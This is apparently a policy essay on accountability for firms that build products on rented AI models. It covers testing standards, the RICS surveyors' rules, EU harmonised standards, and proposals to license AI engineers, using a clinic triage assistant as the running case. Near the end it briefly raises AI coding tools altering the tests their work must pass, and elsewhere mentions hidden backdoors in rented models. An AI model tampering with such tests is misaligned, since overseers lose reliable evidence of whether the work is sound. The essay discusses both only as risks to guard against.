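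NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, deals with companies more than with individuals, but several parts suit integrators well. A company should monitor the pre-trained models it uses, prepare for failures in other companies' AI, and measure its system's performance under "conditions similar to deployment". In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, with 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions. One action is to avoid judging a system's abilities from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments", a description that fits the vibe checks many product teams begin with.

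An auditor could check most of this from the clinic firm's records. But NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate. If the firm allowed its assistant to miss 5% of emergencies, or 100 patients a year, and documented that decision properly, the auditor would find no numerical limit in the framework that the firm had exceeded.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard published in December 2023, has the same gap. A company must "define and document verification and validation measures" for its AI systems and have a process for ensuring that what it buys from suppliers fits its approach to responsible AI. It can leave out some of the standard's controls if it justifies the omission. Independent auditors can certify a company and normally return every year, so a customer does not have to rely on the company's own account. The certificate shows that the company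 has a procedure for testing, but the procedure might still be to test 30 emergencies.

A model provider's certificate is even weaker evidence, because it concerns how the provider manages its own work, and the auditor will not have seen the clinic's instructions, documents or patients.

Singapore's Starter Kit, the voluntary guide from IMDA, covers testing in much more detail. Its central duties are to set a pass mark in advance and to test the finished product, and an outsider can check both. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, also provides software with ready-made tests. According to its *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, these cover invented facts, undesirable content, data disclosure and hostile prompts. A clinic could rerun them on the assistant and compare its results with the firm's.

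The software also grades each result from A to E, which could mislead a buyer. Under the instructions in AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the tester chooses how many prompts to run, and the grade depends on the score, so an A from 20 prompts looks the same as an A from 2,000. An A for data disclosure also does not show that the assistant recognises a heart attack, so the clinic firm would still have to write its own emergency cases.

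AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) lists suggestions from the companies that tried this kind of testing, including industry standards on what to test and how, and an accreditation scheme for testing. Accreditation would help a clinic that cannot judge the quality of a test report itself.

### Whether reading a code changes decisions

A code can influence a court even if engineers never read it, but it prevents injuries only if somebody acts on it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that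 the backbone was ACM's Code of Ethics, and had them read a short version with the option to open the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 situations, many adapted from questions developers had posted online, by choosing one of two actions or "unsure".

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, among students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

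The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 27 percentage points or more on any one question. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the result shows only that the code added little to that message. Participants said what they would do in an imaginary job, and those given the code had read it only once. The experiment cannot rule out that years of training in a code, or a colleague who cites it in a meeting, would make a difference.

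Knowledge of a real scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, but 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues did not control who knew the story, and students who follow such news may be more careful. Still, a code for integrators could easily include accounts of real failures, such as the failure of ChatGPT Health's suicide banner.

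Studies disagree about whether company codes reduce unethical decisions. The 2018 experiment found no effect, and neither did the 1998 study of business students whose design it followed. However, the 2018 paper's literature review cites six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present. Enforcement may explain part of the disagreement. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño pooled three decades of research in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010). They found that having a code made no detectable difference to unethical choices, but enforcing one was associated with fewer of them.

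### The surveyors' binding rules

*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets binding rules on AI for members of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), who value buildings, inspect them for faults and manage construction costs. The rules took effect on 9 March 2026 and apply worldwide whenever AI has a material impact on a surveying service, for example when a surveyor relies on an AI summary to write a report. They concentrate on AI bought from someone else, because most members get theirs that way.

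Before buying such a system, a firm must ask the supplier in writing about at least:

- the accuracy, relevance and diversity of the training data, including known gaps and risks of bias;
- compliance with data protection and confidentiality law;
- permission to use data about individuals;
- who took part in developing the system;
- its environmental impact;
- the type and extent of the supplier's liability.

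A supplier may refuse to answer, as a large model provider well might when the customer is small. The firm may still buy the system, but it must work out what risks the missing information creates and record them in a risk register, which it reviews at least every three months.

The firm must then decide in writing whether the AI's output is reliable enough for its purpose. A named, qualified surveyor must make or supervise that decision and accept responsibility for using the output. If AI produces a high volume of outputs, the firm can check random samples instead. It must also tell clients in advance when it will use AI, and explain how they can object or seek redress.

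In disciplinary proceedings, RICS takes these rules into account when it decides whether a member acted competently. It can reprimand, fine or expel a member. An expelled surveyor can still do much of the same work but can no longer use the title "chartered surveyor", which many clients and lenders insist on. Pullinger and Rowlands expect judges to consider the rules too, so a missing record could count against a firm in court as well as in disciplinary proceedings. CMS's *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026) points out that the rules also matter to professional indemnity insurers. To find out how a firm uses AI, an insurer can now ask for the risk register and written decisions that the rules require.

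The rules are much stricter about records than about testing. The list of questions for the supplier does not include how often the system is wrong. A firm must record how far anyone has tested the system in practice, but could apparently comply by writing that nobody had. Even the section for members who build their own AI requires a sustainability assessment but no accuracy test. Ward (2026) explains in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* that a conduct standard sets requirements without technical detail, and that RICS will review this one regularly.

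For the clinic assistant, the sampling rule would do little, because random checks find missed emergencies very slowly and the rules set no minimum sample size.

The most useful part of the surveyors' rules to copy would be the requirement that a named person sign a reasoned decision. At the clinic firm, one engineer may choose the model, another write the instructions and a manager approve the release, and each can assume that somebody else checked how the system handles emergencies. Requiring one of them to sign would at least settle whose job that was. The surveyors' rules have been in force for only nine months, so it is too early to know whether signing makes people more careful or just produces more paperwork.

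### The European standards in late 2026

The EU's harmonised standards should eventually give integrators the most legal certainty, but most are unfinished. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

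The first standard covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists other forthcoming standards.

| Subject | Standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Creates a presumption of compliance |
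| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft; German consultation closed on 11 November |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, in three parts | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |

A clinic firm that follows EN 18286, the first standard, can show that it meets Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. It gets no presumption that it has managed the risks properly under Article 9 or that the assistant is accurate enough under Article 15, which matter most to a patient with chest pain. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything".

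Later standards may not answer them fully either. Standards that have to suit exam marking, recruitment and triage can specify how to measure errors, but they can hardly set a limit on missed heart attacks. Doctors and medical regulators would have to set that limit.

The delay has also led to shortcuts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional, temporary procedure under which a draft can skip the final formal vote if the consultation goes well. The committee then addresses any comments in the next version. A flaw reported during the consultation could therefore remain in a standard that authorities must accept as showing compliance.

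Model providers have no harmonised standard, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for one. It refers providers to a voluntary code of practice, which European Parliament Research notes cannot create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does. An integrator therefore cannot expect different providers to document the same things, measured in the same way.

### Speed, vagueness and industry influence

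Codes are supposed to be quicker than courts, and the less binding ones are. IMDA released its testing guide for consultation in May 2025 and published version 1.0 eight months later, in January 2026. The first European standard took almost three and a half years to go from the Commission's request to legal effect, although it covers only quality management. More scrutiny is reasonable for a document that binds regulators, but during those years providers replaced most of the models that integrators were using when the work began.

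The case for expertise is stronger. Besides its pilot, IMDA drew on comments from more than 60 companies, and few judges could have identified the same practical problems. But the guide's suggested sample sizes are too small for the clinic assistant. A court that treated the guide as all that reasonable care requires would excuse a firm that had tested far too little.

Vague duties avoid that mistake but help a court less. Each side's expert could tell a judge that the phrase "a well-founded belief" supported their client. A code can be precise without setting one limit for every product. It could, for example, require a firm to report how many emergencies it tested the assistant on, how many the assistant missed and the highest failure rate consistent with that result. A clinic could then compare two products, and an outside tester could check the figures.

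Influence over the drafting is harder to correct. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. When the group asked the Commission which organisations the experts worked for, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing this. Large companies can pay staff to attend technical meetings for years, while a small integrator or a patients' group usually cannot. The drafters may set weak requirements, and they may also write procedures that a company with a compliance department can follow easily but a firm of eight people cannot.

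The European Commission answered that seven of its officials observe the committee, that the Commission reviews each finished standard, and that the European Parliament and member states can object afterwards. It accepted that standard-setting is a private activity and that it may not rewrite technical content that satisfies the law. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning.

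On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. In the decision, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), the Ombudsman accepted that the Commission's review is meaningful but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The decision does not settle whether the standards favour large companies, and outsiders will find that hard to judge while they cannot see who wrote them.

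Governments can also change a code for political reasons. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. Those changes would not affect how a firm tests for missed heart attacks, but if a company defines care by a government framework, a new administration can change that definition.

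## Whether integrators should be licensed

A surveyor expelled by RICS loses a title, but an American civil engineer who loses a licence has to stop work, because state law reserves the work for licence holders. Some engineers and academics want people who build AI products to risk losing the right to work too. An engineer at the clinic firm would then have a better reason to refuse a manager who insisted on releasing an untested assistant.

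### What an engineering licence does

Each American state licenses engineers under its own law. Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Engineering Practice Act*, an applicant normally needs an approved engineering degree, four years of practice, references from at least three engineers, and passes in the required exams. Someone with a related science degree needs eight years of practice. The licence then has several effects:

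- Reserved work: nobody without a licence may practise engineering or accept payment for it, unless an exemption applies.
- Reserved title: with a few exceptions, only licence holders may call themselves engineers.
- Sign-off: engineers put a personal seal on their plans and reports, and public officials may accept engineering plans only if they bear one.
- Discipline: the state board can reprimand an engineer or suspend or revoke the licence for gross negligence, incompetence or misconduct. It can also impose fines of up to $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts separately.

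The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, explains in *Responsible Charge* that an engineer who seals work must personally control or supervise it from conception to completion, not just review the paperwork at the end.

In 1981 a walkway collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to the design, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed and held the engineer whose seal was on the final design responsible for all of it. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers. The clinic firm runs the same risk if several people build the assistant and nobody is responsible for the whole.

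According to Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026), many European countries give engineers the authority to certify or sign off work in their field. Britain has no general licence, so anyone can work as an engineer, but only people on a professional register may use the title Chartered Engineer. British law does reserve some dangerous work, such as fitting gas boilers, for people on a compulsory register.

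### The industrial exemption

Most American engineers never get a licence. *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) reports that 31% of civil engineers but only 9% of electrical engineers were licensed in 2012. Civil engineers often design roads and buildings for the public, while electrical engineers more often work for manufacturers, whose staff are usually exempt. When states began to license engineers in the early 20th century, most employers opposed strict rules but would accept licensing if unlicensed staff could still do most of the work. NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions* counts exemptions of some kind in 53 states and territories.

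The Texas exemption covers a company's staff when they design, make, integrate or service the company's own products, and the law expressly counts software as a product. The clinic firm sells its own assistant, so its engineers would not need licences in Texas. They could also put "engineer" on their business cards, as long as they did not offer engineering services to the public. A freelancer who designed assistants for clinics would fall outside the exemption, but would need a licence only if the work counted as engineering, which the law defines at length without mentioning AI.

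Any new licence that kept this exemption would therefore not cover most integrators. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) recommends abolishing such exemptions, arguing that somebody in every chain of decisions should have an overriding duty to safety. The change would bring work to NSPE's members and affect every manufacturer in the country, including those whose products have nothing to do with AI.

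Texas law already contains a narrower remedy. The state board may require a licensed engineer to design and seal certain manufactured products if necessary for public safety. The board could try to use that power for AI medical assistants and leave the exemption in place for everything else.

### Sharma's proposal

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, makes the fullest case for licensing in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). She blames many AI failures on poor engineering, citing a review of 62 models for detecting or assessing Covid-19 on chest scans, none of which was fit for clinical use. She wants to make it illegal to build commercial AI products without a licence, so that an engineer who made basic errors in a medical product could lose the right to work.

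Under her plan, Congress would create a federal licensing board, since AI products cross state lines. The board and professional associations would write detailed technical and ethical standards for each field, and disciplinary tribunals would punish engineers who broke them. Whoever gave a product final approval would be responsible for all the work behind it, from the choice of data to the tests.

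The board would also decide what counts as AI engineering. Sharma would include training a model and probably configuring one, but she leaves open whether to include testing. Writing instructions for a rented model and connecting it to documents are forms of configuration, so the clinic firm's engineers would probably need licences. Academic research and open-source work would not require a licence.

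In return, courts would judge licensed engineers by their profession's own standards, employers would probably pay for their insurance, and engineers could refuse dangerous orders by pointing to the rules. A licence would also help engineers leave large companies and start their own. Sharma opposes licensing companies or models instead of engineers, partly because that would keep talented people at the biggest firms.

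Choi doubted that customary care suited AI developers, because their field was young and had few agreed practices. Sharma answers that both are reasons to create a profession, because a licensing board would force engineers to agree on standards. She argues that changing the legal test would achieve little without such a board, and that courts will not treat engineers as professionals until engineers need a licence to practise.

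Her answer works best for things engineers know how to do but often skip. A board could require integrators to fix an acceptance threshold in advance and to report how many independent emergencies they tested, but it could not teach them to find a hidden backdoor in a rented model if nobody knows how. American doctors raised their standards partly by adding subjects such as bacteriology to medical training, which was possible only because scientists had made discoveries worth teaching.

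The main objection to judging integrators by custom is that their customs are poor. Licensing would make that objection much weaker if the board wrote demanding standards and enforced them. But if the engineers on the board wrote lax standards, courts would have to defer to them.

### Protecting the public from the profession

Sharma accepts that a profession can use licensing to protect itself by lowering its own standards, failing to punish its members or keeping out competitors. She notes that American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, which is hard to justify on safety grounds.

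She proposes several safeguards. The board would have proper funding and as many members who don't practise AI engineering as members who do. It would publish its disciplinary decisions, and a separate agency such as the FTC could enforce the standards. Legislatures would avoid writing technical standards into statutes, where they go out of date.

Sharma also relies on antitrust law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a board made up mostly of practising dentists had ordered beauticians and others to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court held that such a board can be liable for suppressing competition unless the state actively supervises it. That precedent may not constrain the board Sharma proposes, however, because it would be a federal body and American antitrust law generally does not apply to federal agencies. The balance of members would therefore matter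 more than she suggests.

### What happened to software licensing

In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers. No software exam existed, so the board could excuse applicants from exams if they had 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree. ACM, the computing society, opposed licensing in 1999 because it thought licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. In 2000, it left a joint project with the IEEE Computer Society because the project had become too closely tied to licensing.

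Supporters of licensing software engineers kept pushing for a national exam, and C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that ten state boards backed one. NCEES, the council of state boards that runs the exams, first offered it in 2013. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) lists the exam's developers, including NSPE itself, the IEEE Computer Society and the Texas board.

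Few people took the software exam. NCEES counted 81 candidates in the first five sittings and only 19 registrations for the sixth, in April 2018. In one season, according to NCEES, 16 people took the software exam for the first time and 63% of them passed, while the electrical power exam had 1,608 first-time takers. NCEES withdrew the software exam after April 2019.

One obstacle was that candidates first had to pass an exam in general engineering. IEEE-USA InSight explains that many competent software engineers had not studied for it. The industrial exemption was probably a bigger obstacle. A software engineer at a product company could spend months preparing for both exams and gain no right that unlicensed colleagues lacked. The software exam's failure is therefore good evidence against an optional licence but weak evidence against a compulsory one.

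The engineering regulator in Alberta, Canada, asked a court to stop Jobber, a company that makes software for home-service businesses, from calling unlicensed staff "software engineers". In November 2023 the judge refused, finding that the staff were not practising engineering as the law defined it and that nobody had shown a risk of harm to the public. The provincial government also changed the law to let unlicensed people use the title, after technology companies complained that the restriction made it harder to hire.

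The judge might have been more concerned about software that decides whether a patient needs an ambulance. The dispute still shows how hard it is to take a title away from thousands of people who already use it.

### Registration in Britain and newer proposals

The British Computer Society (BCS) makes a more limited case in *Living with AI and Emerging Technologies* (2024), which recommended that everyone in a high-stakes technology job, especially in AI, be a registered professional who meets independent standards of competence and ethics. BCS has linked its campaign to the Post Office scandal, in which British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many on evidence from faulty accounting software.

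Registration might have given engineers who knew about the faults a clearer duty to speak up. But the Post Office's managers and lawyers also kept defending the software, and an engineers' register would not have covered them. BCS runs professional registers, so it too would benefit from its proposal.

NSPE now wants anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same standards as a licensed engineer. An earlier version of its statement, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), did not include people who deploy AI. Adding them could extend the standards to the clinic's own staff, who are unlikely to have engineering degrees.

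Some regulators have extended existing licences instead of creating new ones. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' guidelines on AI (2025) make licence holders fully responsible for their work, however much of it AI did, and require them to keep records of the AI's inputs and outputs. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. That law protects patients through the therapist's licence, regardless of who wrote the software.

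### Does licensing improve quality?

Economists have found more evidence that licensing raises prices than that it improves quality. The White House's *Occupational Licensing* (2015) found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of the 12 studies it reviewed on quality, but with higher prices in nine of the 11 on prices.

*Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) measures the quality of dental care unusually well, by comparing the teeth of 464 Air Force recruits who grew up in states with stricter or looser rules for dentists. Recruits from the strictest states did not have healthier teeth, although dental prices there were about 11% higher. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) examines states that let nurse practitioners do more without a doctor. Stricter rules raised the price of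 a child's check-up by 3% to 16% and had no detectable effect on infant deaths.

Midwife licensing is the best counterexample. American states and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. Anderson, Brown and colleagues used those differences in timing in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020) and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%.

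The results may differ because the studies compared different things. The dentists all had licences and years of training, so their study measured the value of making a strict system stricter. Many of the midwives had no formal training, and licensing set a minimum standard for the first time. Integrators are more like the midwives. Many have never learned how many cases they need to test to show that a failure is rare, and a short exam could check for that knowledge.

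Hur and colleagues compared engineers' pay across states from 2001 to 2012. Engineers earned 2.4% more in the states with the strictest licensing rules, but the difference shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.7% after the researchers adjusted for education, experience and other differences. Licensing probably had little effect on pay because unlicensed engineers could do most of the same work. A compulsory licence for integrators would remove competition from unlicensed workers. The study did not measure whether stricter rules made engineers' work safer.

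Suppose the clinic firm employs four engineers at $150,000 each and compulsory licensing raises their pay by 10%. Licensing would then cost the firm $60,000 a year. If it made a careless firm adopt the $60,000 testing programme, the total cost would be $120,000 and patients would avoid $300,000 of harm. But if the firm already tested properly, licensing would have to prevent more than 60% of the remaining $100,000 of harm to be worth its cost. Licensing therefore makes most sense if courts and regulators have no cheaper way to get firms to test.

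### How well a licence fits integration work

ACM's old objection, that nobody agrees on what a competent software engineer must know, is even stronger for integrators. Prompting techniques change with each model, so an exam on them would soon be out of date. When NCEES approved the software exam, it expected to need up to three years to prepare it. A licensing exam could instead test lasting skills, such as estimating a failure rate, spotting related test cases and deciding when to withdraw a product. The clinic's patients also most need the engineers to have these skills.

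Responsible charge is harder to apply to a rented model, because nobody at the clinic firm supervised its training and nobody there can inspect it. A structural engineer doesn't supervise the steelworks either, but chooses the beam, checks its rating and takes responsibility for using it. An integrator could likewise take responsibility for choosing, testing and limiting a model. The comparison fails if the provider can change the model after the engineer signs, so the signature should cover only a dated version and lapse when the model changes.

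A licence required only of people working in the country would not cover foreign suppliers. Texas requires engineers to seal their plans for any project to be built or used in the state, and a licensing law for integrators could likewise apply wherever patients use the product. A Texas regulator could do little to an unlicensed developer in another country, but it could forbid Texas clinics to buy that developer's assistant. It could not easily stop patients from downloading the assistant themselves.

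A 2018 EU directive also requires member states to show that a restriction on access to a profession is proportionate before they adopt it, which means considering whether a milder rule would work. A government that wanted to license every integrator would have to explain why regulating only the riskiest products would not be enough.

The clinic manager who sets up an assistant in an afternoon is the hardest case. If the law reserved all configuration of AI models for licence holders, many teachers, shopkeepers and office workers would be breaking it. But an exemption for people who aren't engineers would cover many of those most likely to skip the tests. Sharma suggests the board could adjust its definition over time and create different levels of licence. A better solution is to define the reserved work by what the tool is used for, so that the manager could build one for staff rotas but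 would need to involve a qualified person before letting one advise patients.

AI-written code creates the opposite problem, because a qualified person may be present but barely understand what the code does. Engineers Europe advises engineers to treat AI output as preliminary and verify it, since they cannot delegate their responsibility to a tool. NSPE's definition of responsible charge excludes reviewing finished documents without taking part in the work. The many approvals without comment that He and colleagues found would therefore not count as professional sign-off under that definition.

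Licensing engineers would not give them more time to read code, so a board that insisted on line-by-line review would probably get signatures from people who had not read the code. Engineers could instead keep control by writing the requirements before the AI starts, deciding which tests the result must pass, and checking that the AI has not altered those tests.

### Narrower options

A narrower rule could provide much of the benefit of licensing for the clinic assistant. The table shows how several options would handle the situations that make individual licences awkward.

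| Option | The clinic manager builds the assistant | A foreign firm sells it to the clinic | The provider replaces the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for every AI engineer | Illegal without a licence | Illegal without a licence, but hard to enforce abroad | A licensed engineer decides what to retest |
| Protected title | Allowed | Allowed | No effect |
| Sign-off for high-stakes systems | Needs a qualified person's signature | Clinic may not use it without a signature | Needs a new signature |
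| Licence for firms | Clinic needs a licence or must hire a licensed firm | Clinic may buy only from a licensed firm | Regulator can inspect the firm's procedure |
| Product approval | Needs approval | Needs approval | May need fresh approval |

A protected title, such as "registered AI engineer", would be the least burdensome option. Clinics and insurers could insist on it, while everybody else carried on as before. But it would not stop an unregistered person from building a dangerous assistant, and American courts limit how far a state can restrict the use of ordinary words. Oregon fined Mats Järlström, who had an engineering degree but no licence, after he called himself an engineer while criticising the timing of traffic lights. In 2018 a federal judge held that the state's restriction on the title violated his right to free speech.

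If firms needed licences, the rules would cover the managers who set budgets and release dates. The regulator could also require insurance, so that badly injured patients would be compensated even if the firm had only $2 million. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover debts. The authority checked the firm's procedures first, and named solicitors remain accountable for the output. Sharma reasonably worries that licensing would favour large companies, but a regulator could reduce the problem by requiring licences only for firms that sell high-stakes products and by charging small firms less.

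Product approval comes closest to addressing what matters to the patient, because the regulator can ask how many emergencies the assistant misses. It also works regardless of who built the product or how much of the code AI wrote. The assistant probably already needs an independent assessment in the EU as a medical device. But approval is slow, and a firm may delay a useful repair if every change requires another assessment. An assessor who sees the product once a year may also miss problems that someone inside the firm would notice within a week.

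One option is to require sign-off from a qualified person inside the firm. NSPE's *AI Advances* describes a similar proposal, in which a licensed engineer or certified individual could approve or reject an AI project to protect the public. Britain has used this approach for reservoirs since the 1970s. Garden ponds are exempt, but the owner of a large reservoir must appoint an engineer from an official panel to supervise it and have another inspect it at least every ten years.

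Medical software already has signatories of this kind. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must have access to a person responsible for regulatory compliance, who makes sure that devices are properly checked before release. The manufacturer may not penalise that person for doing the job. In England, DCB0129, a safety standard for NHS software, has long required the manufacturer to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. A clinician who carelessly approved a dangerous product could face disciplinary proceedings from a professional regulator.

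Neither role requires any skill in testing AI. The compliance officer may be a lawyer, and the clinician may not know that 3,000 reworded cases can provide less evidence than 300 independent ones. For the clinic assistant, a sensible first step would be to require the signatory to pass an exam in testing AI or work with someone who has. Assuming ten days of a qualified person's time costs $15,000 a year, the requirement would pay for itself if it prevented one serious error every six years. The qualified person would also need the power to stop a release and legal protection against dismissal for using it, because the firm could otherwise replace them with someone more willing to approve the release.
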